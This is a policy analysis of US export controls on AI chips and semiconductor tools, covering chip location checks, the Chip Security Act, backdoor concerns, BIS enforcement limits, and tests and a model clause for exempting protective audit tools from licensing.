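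As announced, the requirement applies to neoclouds, so a smuggler posing as a university or a manufacturer might avoid it. A shell company could also install the program, pass the first checks and then unplug its chips. Nvidia would at least notice that the chips had stopped communicating, whereas a smuggler's buyer currently may not have to account for its chips until an inspector visits.

Nvidia can make the program a condition of doing business, but only BIS can offer the program's users easier licensing. BIS could try this on a small scale, for example by giving faster review to a Malaysian cloud company whose existing chips have responded to every check for a year. It could then compare how often inspectors find chips missing there and at similar companies. This comparison would provide better evidence than the January rule has.

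### Feasibility, cost and commercial interests

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

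Foster's account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the bill's success. He acknowledged that Nvidia never put the statement in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia required some of its customers to use similar technology, which suggests that Foster was right about basic feasibility. "Untested" is still partly fair, because a program that works on 100,000 chips with cooperative owners may not work against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and wants to deceive the program.

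Supporters also reply that no company has to use signal delays. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that the bill accepts physical checks and claims that companies can choose the method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that audits would suit data centres without an internet connection. Under the June text, however, Commerce decides which mechanisms to require and may vary them by region and company, so whether companies get a choice depends on the regulations.

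The cost is unclear. The Congressional Budget Office expects the demands for information to cost less than $214 million a year in total for companies that need no licence. It did not count the cost of the security mechanisms for licensed exporters, because its rules do not treat a new condition on a licence as a mandate.

A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that he voted for strict export controls on commercial satellites in 1998, and that foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US controls. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

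The comparison is weaker for a location check than for a sales ban, since the customer still gets the chip. But it still applies to customers who would rather buy a slower chip than one that reports its location to the US government. Easier licensing would give those customers something in exchange for accepting the check, which is a good reason for Congress to add it to the bill.

Some of the bill's supporters also have a financial interest in it. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it in June 2026, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They could profit from a legal requirement to track chips, just as chip companies could lose sales from one. The tracking companies may gain less than they hope if Nvidia keeps giving its program away. These interests don't make either side wrong, but Commerce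 should not rely on a vendor's own tests when it decides which mechanisms work.

### The backdoor dispute

Chinese officials treat tracking features as a possible threat to China's security. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote "kill switches", and its chief security officer argued that such features would help hackers.

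The worry extends beyond chips for China. The Fudan University article warns that if location checks became a condition of a licence exception, even research institutes in Europe or Asia could fall within "the traceable reach of the U.S. regulatory system". DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government requirement for such checks would make foreign customers doubt the privacy and reliability of American technology, even though companies have good commercial reasons to locate their own chips.

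Burga replies that a location check sends no private data and reveals only a chip's general location. That answers the charge of spying if the buyer can confirm that the check does nothing else. As with the Clipper chip, a promise from the manufacturer will not convince everyone. Nvidia could publish the code that runs on the chip and let buyers test it, but buyers would still have to trust the hardware.

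A kill switch is more serious because it could let a foreign government shut down a data centre. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area), hardware changes for location checks, or anything that meaningfully weakens cybersecurity. But it does not forbid Commerce from requiring such features under other powers, so it may not reassure foreign buyers much.

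Some American proposals go further than location checks. Burga's second route to certification would be for chips that slow down when an operating licence lapses. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and the system would check for it before letting a chip connect. Chinese officials may be wrong about what the H20 contains, but they have reason to think some American lawmakers want to control chips remotely after sale.

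BIS could reduce the suspicion by certifying a location check separately from any feature that limits performance. A buyer in Malaysia could then accept the location check without accepting limits on performance. If a single certificate covered both, buyers who objected to remote control might reject location checks as well.

### A located chip can still be misused

A chip can pass every location check at its approved address in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents it to train a model that the company could not train on chips at home. The checks measure signal delay, which is the same whoever the customer is. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this problem, but it relies on customer records, which a location check does not produce.

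Location checks prove even less about chips sold legally to China. A reply from Shenzhen would confirm that an H200 was in the country BIS had approved. But the check has an error of tens or hundreds of miles, so it could not show whether the chip was still at Tencent or had moved to a military laboratory in the same city. An audit could establish which building the chip was in, but inspectors would still need to find out who was using it and for what.

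Features that limit use could help more, but they are harder to build. Burga's draft rule would let chip companies apply for easier licensing based on location checks after 60 days, but based on performance limits only after 10 months. He acknowledges that some mechanisms may need years of research to be secure.

The relief should therefore match what the feature can verify. If a Malaysian buyer's quota exists to prevent smuggling, a reliable location check could justify raising it. But the check would not be a reason to let that buyer rent more computing to Chinese firms, because the chips would stay in Malaysia while the firms used them.

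## Tests for deciding which tools qualify, and how each can be abused

Any exemption for protective tools needs a test to distinguish them from other tools. For example, BIS could allow larger shipments in return for a location check only after establishing that it really is one. Drafters can base the test on a closed list of items, or on a tool's design, stated purpose, recipient, or measured effect on chip output or computing power. US law already uses all five tests somewhere, and each can be cheated in a different way.

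### A closed list of items

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, which contains the EAR's definitions, lists the parts that never count as "specially designed" for a controlled product: fasteners, washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder. The bureau's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that the government used a list to avoid a subjective word such as "insignificant". An equally trivial part that isn't on the list doesn't qualify for this exclusion, though another rule may exclude it.

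An exporter can apply such a list quickly, but the list goes out of date. If someone invents a better seal next year, it will need a licence until BIS adds it. An entry that gives only a tool's name can also cover too much. "Electronic seal" would include a seal with a restricted AI chip inside, so the entry should describe a seal that can do nothing except record when someone opened it.

The likely abuse is lobbying. A company that sells wafer trackers might ask BIS to list only trackers that use its patented method, or to word the entry loosely enough to cover its production software. The company will know far more about the product than the officials do. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology review chip security features before any become compulsory, so that policy does not rest on "vendor assurances". The same kind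 of review would suit a list of exempt tools.

An expiry date also helps. If each entry lapses after three years unless BIS publishes evidence for renewing it, an outdated entry can lapse without anyone noticing that it is outdated. However, this creates uncertainty for honest users, since a fab that installs an audit log under a ten-year contract cannot be sure of getting updates in the fourth year. BIS could reduce this uncertainty by letting installed tools keep receiving repairs and security fixes. Expiry is still a poor substitute for independent review, because it gives lobbyists a regular date to prepare for.

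### The tool's design

"Specially designed" is the EAR's main design test. BIS has used the present definition since October 2013, and it works by "catch and release".

The definition covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a control describes. It covers parts, accessories and software more easily, because they only need to be for use in or with a listed product, but it also has six exclusions for them. For example, it excludes a part if an uncontrolled product already in production uses the same one. Three of the six exclusions depend on what the developer intended, which the exporter must prove with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts.

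BIS illustrates the first stage with a garage door opener. One entry on the control list covers devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal to trigger something at a distance, but its range is short and its coding is simple. It has none of the properties that make a good detonator, so it is not specially designed as one.

The definition of "specially designed" applies differently in an exemption. According to the FAQs, an exporter who uses the term to escape a control applies only the first stage and ignores the releases. This makes sense because the releases exist to free items from control, which the exemption already does. But the first stage is broad, so an exemption that uses the term is broad too. If BIS exempted "accessories specially designed for wafer counters", the exemption might cover any accessory made for use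 with a wafer counter, including a camera sharp enough to find defects.

A whole machine can have properties peculiarly responsible for checking wafers and also be very good at raising yield, and the definition does not require it to do only one job. A drafter therefore needs to add "and limited to", as the exclusion for software updates does. The exemption for recommender systems uses the stricter phrase "exclusively designed and exclusively used".

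The stricter wording excludes some harmless tools, such as an ordinary barcode reader that can count wafer carriers but wasn't specially designed for audits. The test is also hard to apply. The law firm Steptoe calls the "peculiarly responsible" standard highly vague and notes that a product's classification may change as the market changes.

A seller can relabel a production inspection machine to pass a design test by hiding the menu that shows defects and printing a brochure about audits. The requirement for documents from the time of development would expose the new brochure, but that requirement is part of the releases, which do not apply to exemptions, so the drafter would have to write it into the exemption. Even then, a seller could plan its next model around the exemption and have the right documents from the start.

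The definition's rule on equivalent parts is harder to get around. BIS treats two parts as equivalent if they have the same function and performance and differ only in ways needed to make them fit. A civilian aircraft's fuel pump still counts as the same part if someone reshapes it to fit a military aircraft, but not if they also change its fuel flow. A drafter could apply this rule in reverse, so that an "audit station" counts as a controlled inspection machine if it performs like one, whatever its casing looks like.

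The main safeguard is a limit on what the tool can do. The limit should be in the hardware, because a buyer can undo a software lock with a downloaded key. This makes the tool somewhat less useful to honest users. For example, an auditor who notices something odd cannot take a closer look with a deliberately crude camera. The manufacturer also has to build and support a separate model.

### The stated purpose

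A purpose test exempts a transfer based on what the parties say it is for. The exclusion for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" works this way. Russia used a similar exception, for the safe operation of reactors, to supply fuel to Tarapur.

This test suits urgent and unpredictable work, since nobody can list in advance every file a hacked company will need. It is also the easiest test to pass dishonestly, because a seller can name some protective use for almost any production tool. It can also exclude honest people, a risk commenters raised with BIS about the word "necessary" in the incident-response definition.

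Know-how can pass between engineers without leaving a record. Suppose an American supplier sends an engineer to install a wafer counter at an advanced Chinese fab, and the fab's staff ask why one of their etching machines leaves more faults than the others. The answer could be worth more to them than the counter. The engineer would still have installed the counter as planned, and the shipping papers would list only the counter.

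BIS already separates instructions for using something from deeper know-how in its definition of "build-to-print" technology. This technology lets a capable user make or repair a product from drawings without learning the design methods, the detailed manufacturing know-how or how to improve the process. It includes inspection criteria only if the user needs them to check that the product is acceptable. An exemption could similarly cover instructions for installing and operating a counter, but not advice on what its readings mean for production. BIS's definition also requires that the user need no help from the provider, which would be too strict for most installations.

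BIS could enforce this limit by requiring approved manuals and recorded training sessions. Honest suppliers would have to pay for the recordings, and their repairs would take longer. If a fault in the fab's own machinery keeps causing the counter to misread carriers, the engineer might not be allowed to explain how to fix that fault.

### The recipient

License Exception ACE favours certain recipients, such as US subsidiaries and banks, and License Exception GOV exempts equipment for IAEA inspectors. BIS's validated end-user programme also lets approved foreign sites receive certain items without a licence.

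A recipient test exempts exports to trusted recipients, so regulators don't have to judge the tool itself. It can therefore exempt a tool that would do a lot of harm if others got it, and block a harmless one because the buyer is a new auditing firm with no record. In chip controls, the site that most needs auditing is also the least likely to be on a trusted list.

An exempted tool can change hands after delivery. An auditing firm may sell its old machines to the fab it used to inspect, or a Chinese chipmaker may buy the firm. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes a similar problem with Nvidia's H200 chips. Once the chips are in China, they can be redirected, and shell companies can hide who benefits from them.

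Reports after export address this if the recipient must notify BIS before it transfers a tool, moves it or puts it to a new use. Inspections show whether those reports are true. For an honest user, a report takes little more than staff time, but an inspection can be expensive. A fab may have to escort inspectors through a clean room and hide its customers' designs from them, and it may lose production time.

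BIS can also revoke a recipient's status. It removed three Chinese facilities from the validated end-user programme at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. Revocation stops future shipments but does not bring back machines already delivered. It can also weaken a protective tool, because an audit log that no longer gets security fixes becomes easier to falsify. Honest recipients have to plan for a later government withdrawing an approval that their supply chain depends on.

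### A measured effect

US chip controls depend heavily on measurements. Under Part 772, a logic chip is "advanced-node" if its process is 16/14 nanometres or less or its transistors are not flat. NAND memory, the kind that stores data in phones, qualifies if it has at least 128 layers. A supercomputer is a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The ".z" entries apply performance limits to security products.

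These rules measure the product itself. An exemption for tools would have to measure how much a tool adds to someone else's output, which is much harder. Suppose the limit were a 1% increase in working chips. At a fab with a yield of 20%, the examiner would be looking for a rise to 20.2%. To distinguish a rise of δ from chance, the examiner needs roughly this many chips made with the tool, and as many made without it:

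n = 2 × Y × (1 − Y) × (2 / δ)²

Y is the yield, and the 2 inside the brackets stands for two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. With Y = 0.2 and δ = 0.002, n is 320,000. At 60 chips per wafer, the examiner needs more than 5,000 wafers made with the tool and 5,000 made without it. If the limit were 5%, the examiner would need about 210 of each. Real defects cluster, so the actual numbers would be higher.

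The result would also depend on where the test took place. Nobody would send an untested machine to an advanced Chinese fab to measure how much it helped, so the test would have to happen elsewhere. A fab in Arizona with few defects left to remove might gain almost nothing from a machine that would greatly help a less experienced fab. A strict limit on gains, however, would exclude a security patch merely because it prevents shutdowns.

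Measuring what the tool reveals is more practical. A laboratory could run it on two batches of wafers with the same totals but different defects. If the output is the same for both, engineers cannot use the tool to find the causes of those defects. A simple wafer counter passes this test.

A seller can get around a measured limit by having the counter tested alone and then shipping it with an "optional" program that aligns the fab's lithography machines, or by dividing one powerful machine into modules that each pass. Tang and Tran describe the same weakness in limits on rented computing. If a customer can split a job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold may have to be ten times lower. The test should therefore cover everything in the sale, including later downloads, and shipment records should list every item by serial number or hash.

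For a large supplier, these records mostly extend its normal invoices. They are a greater burden for a small company, and one spare part without an exemption may delay the whole order.

### What BIS can check

The safeguards above depend on staff to read reports and visit sites, and BIS has too few staff. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 were selected for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000.

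This ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is. In reply to a related audit, BIS said that most US exports are outside its authority and that many, such as farm products, pose little risk. But even if BIS used a tenth of its checks, about 17 a year, on exempt tools, which would be a generous share, few shipments would be checked. If exporters made 1,000 such shipments to China a year and BIS chose among them at random, a cheat would have less than a 2% chance of being checked.

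BIS also did not complete all the checks it had approved. Of the 642 approved checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send alerts about overdue work. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, saying these checks are only one part of its enforcement.

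The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS then had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 places abroad, supplemented by travelling agents. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. Auditors examined 157 checks and found that the central system lacked supporting records for 111. Specialists could produce documents for 79 of the 111 on request, but found none for seven. Requiring more reports from exporters will achieve little if the reports are kept in a similar system.

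BIS cites the bad results in almost 20% of its checks aimed at Russia and Belarus as evidence that the checks work. Only 38 of the 676 checks, or 6%, found signs of a violation, and officers could not complete another 94. These figures don't measure how common misuse is, because specialists chose shipments that already looked risky.

BIS has grown and wants to grow much faster. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. In June 2025 it asked for enough money to raise the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). It requested $303 million for fiscal year 2026, but Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* puts that year's funding at $235 million, so Congress appears to have given it much less than it requested.

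The $450 million request for fiscal year 2027 would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, 38 engineers and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers could matter most to an exemption, since someone has to judge whether a "counter" is really an inspection machine. But new staff need training, and according to Torres Trade Law, Kessler testified that investigators already have more cases and leads than they can handle.

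Heavy penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection. In February 2026 the head of BIS enforcement pointed to multimillion-dollar fines against Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true of large cases, but a case generally takes four to five years to close. Fines also do little to deter a foreign buyer with no business in the United States.

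Automatic reports from the tools might save staff time. Burga and members of Tang and Tran's working group would use rough location signals to decide which chips to investigate first. CSIS estimates that a location system would cost under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. But Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, expects false alarms to waste both companies' and BIS's time, and prefers paperwork, end-use checks and tracing chips through the supply chain (Export Compliance Daily, *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, 2025).

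Given these limits, an exemption should rely mainly on safeguards that don't require site visits. A laboratory can test a tool before anyone ships it, an entry can expire automatically, and a missing report can automatically suspend further shipments. A tool that becomes dangerous as soon as its owner breaks a promise would be safe to exempt only if BIS watched the site, and BIS can't currently watch many sites.

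### Five tools under five tests

The table applies one version of each test to the five example tools. Each tool goes to an advanced fab or AI data centre in China. An approved auditor or response firm keeps control of the seal, the attestation software and the incident-response kit, while the fab operates the audit log and the inspection machine.

The closed list names audit logs, seals, attestation software and intrusion detection programs. Under the design test, a tool must be specially designed for, and limited to, securing, counting, inspecting or verifying. Under the purpose test, a tool qualifies if the exporter states that it is for an audit or for defence. Under the recipient test, an approved body must keep control of the tool. Under the effect test, the tool must not meaningfully increase chip output or computing power.

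| Tool | Closed list | Design | Stated purpose | Recipient | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log for a fab | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Uncertain |
| Tamper-evident seal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chip attestation software | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wafer inspection machine | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Incident-response kit | Partial pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Uncertain |

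Every tool passes the purpose test, so that test separates nothing. The tests agree completely only on the seal.

The audit log fails the recipient test because it has to run inside the fab. This failure is a weakness of the test, since a log kept with the auditor would have nothing to record. The uncertainty about the log's effect is a more serious problem. Its machine-by-machine records can help engineers trace defects, and a log without them would pass.

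Attestation software that only checks signatures is "limited" to verifying. If it also makes the chip release its encryption keys, it helps to operate the chip and may no longer count as "limited".

The inspection machine passes the design test because the definition includes the word "inspecting". The machine is designed only to inspect, and inspection is how it raises yield. The word does no harm when the inspector works for someone other than the fab, so a drafter could either delete it or require that only an outside inspector receive the results. The machine fails the list, recipient and effect tests. It fails the effect test because a fab uses it to find faults that engineers can fix.

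The incident-response kit fails the design test because its launcher can attack a network as well as test one. The list includes the detection programs but not the launcher. Cleaning a hacked production line with the kit raises output compared with a shutdown, but not compared with a normal week. The effect test should use normal operation as the baseline, because otherwise it would exclude almost every repair.

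### A model clause

No single test classifies all five tools sensibly, but a combination can do better. The clause below is a drafting exercise with illustrative time limits.

1. An exporter may send a tool named in the annex to a chip factory, a data centre or an auditor without a licence if it meets every condition below. This permission also applies where § 744.23 or § 744.6 would otherwise require a licence.
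2. The tool can only secure, count or verify. It cannot locate or classify defects, adjust a production machine or increase a chip's computing power, and nobody can give it these abilities without replacing hardware.
3. An independent laboratory has tested the tool together with everything else in the sale. Batches with the same totals but different defects produced identical output, including in stored files and at service ports. A tool with the same function and performance as a controlled machine counts as that machine.
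4. The site has agreed to audits by a named auditor, who receives the tool's records directly. Neither may pass the tool on without BIS's permission.
5. The supplier may share only approved instructions for installing and operating the tool. The installers may not sell or service production machines.
6. The exporter reports the serial numbers to BIS within 30 days of shipment, and the auditor confirms every six months that the tool is in place. If a confirmation is missing, further shipments to the site stop until the auditor explains.
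7. Each annex entry expires after three years unless BIS publishes evidence for renewing it. A new version that changes what a tool can measure or control needs a new test.
8. BIS may suspend a tool, a seller or a site at once. Installed tools may still receive security fixes for 90 days unless BIS forbids it.

Paragraph 1 is necessary because no licence exception can override § 744.23. The paragraph does not lift Entity List restrictions, so a listed fab would still need a licence.

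The seal qualifies, as does attestation software that does not unlock the chip. The audit log qualifies if it leaves out the records of individual machines. The inspection machine and the complete incident-response kit do not qualify. Incident responders could not wait for a laboratory in any case, so a separate rule for them could be based on the 48-hour procedure for reactor emergencies.

The clause is expensive for a small supplier, which must pay for a test, separate installers and ongoing reports. A company that sells five seals a year might prefer to apply for a licence. BIS could exempt simple seals from paragraphs 5 and 6, because a misused seal does little harm.

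### An inspection machine sold as an audit device

Suppose a toolmaker tries to sell its wafer inspection machine to an advanced Chinese fab under this clause by renaming it an "audit station" and hiding the screen that shows defects. The machine still would not qualify, because the annex does not list inspection machines and paragraph 3 treats an equivalent machine as the original.

The toolmaker then successfully lobbies for an annex entry for "optical wafer counters". Its machine counts wafers optically, and in the laboratory it shows only totals and stores no images. After delivery, a hidden service key turns the defect maps back on. Testers may well miss the key because they cannot try every command.

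A hardware limit prevents this trick better than a search for hidden software. A counter only needs to read a wafer's serial number, which is visible to the naked eye, while the defects that ruin an advanced chip can be thousands of times smaller. If the camera's resolution is too low to show those defects, no key the fab enters can change that. The entry should therefore set a maximum resolution. Otherwise, the effectiveness of paragraph 2 would depend on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for hidden software.

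The toolmaker's next, better argument is that an auditor needs a sharp camera to check whether the fab is making more advanced chips than it declared. The toolmaker offers a machine that measures a wafer's features, with an information barrier that hides everything except a "yes" or "no" result.

Even this can help the fab if its staff see the answers, because they could use the audit machine as a measuring instrument to adjust their process. They could change the exposure setting of a lithography machine, submit a wafer and note whether the answer changed. If larger settings always produce wider features, ten answers are enough to find the right setting among 1,024, because each answer halves the remaining choices.

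Paragraph 3 would probably catch the machine, since it could give different answers for batches with different feature sizes. But the paragraph refers to "different defects", and the toolmaker could argue that a slightly wide line is not a defect. The drafter should change the phrase to "different defects or dimensions". An auditor who needs this measurement could still have a laboratory abroad examine finished chips, or import the machine under an individual licence and withhold its answers from the fab.

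As a last resort, the toolmaker could sell a counter that does only what it claims to do and have the installer give the fab the valuable help. Paragraph 5 forbids this, and installers who do not work on production machines have less to teach. But the toolmaker could hire a former process engineer through a separate installation company, and that engineer could advise the fab's staff over dinner. Laboratory tests and serial numbers would not reveal this, and BIS would probably never hear of it unless someone complained.
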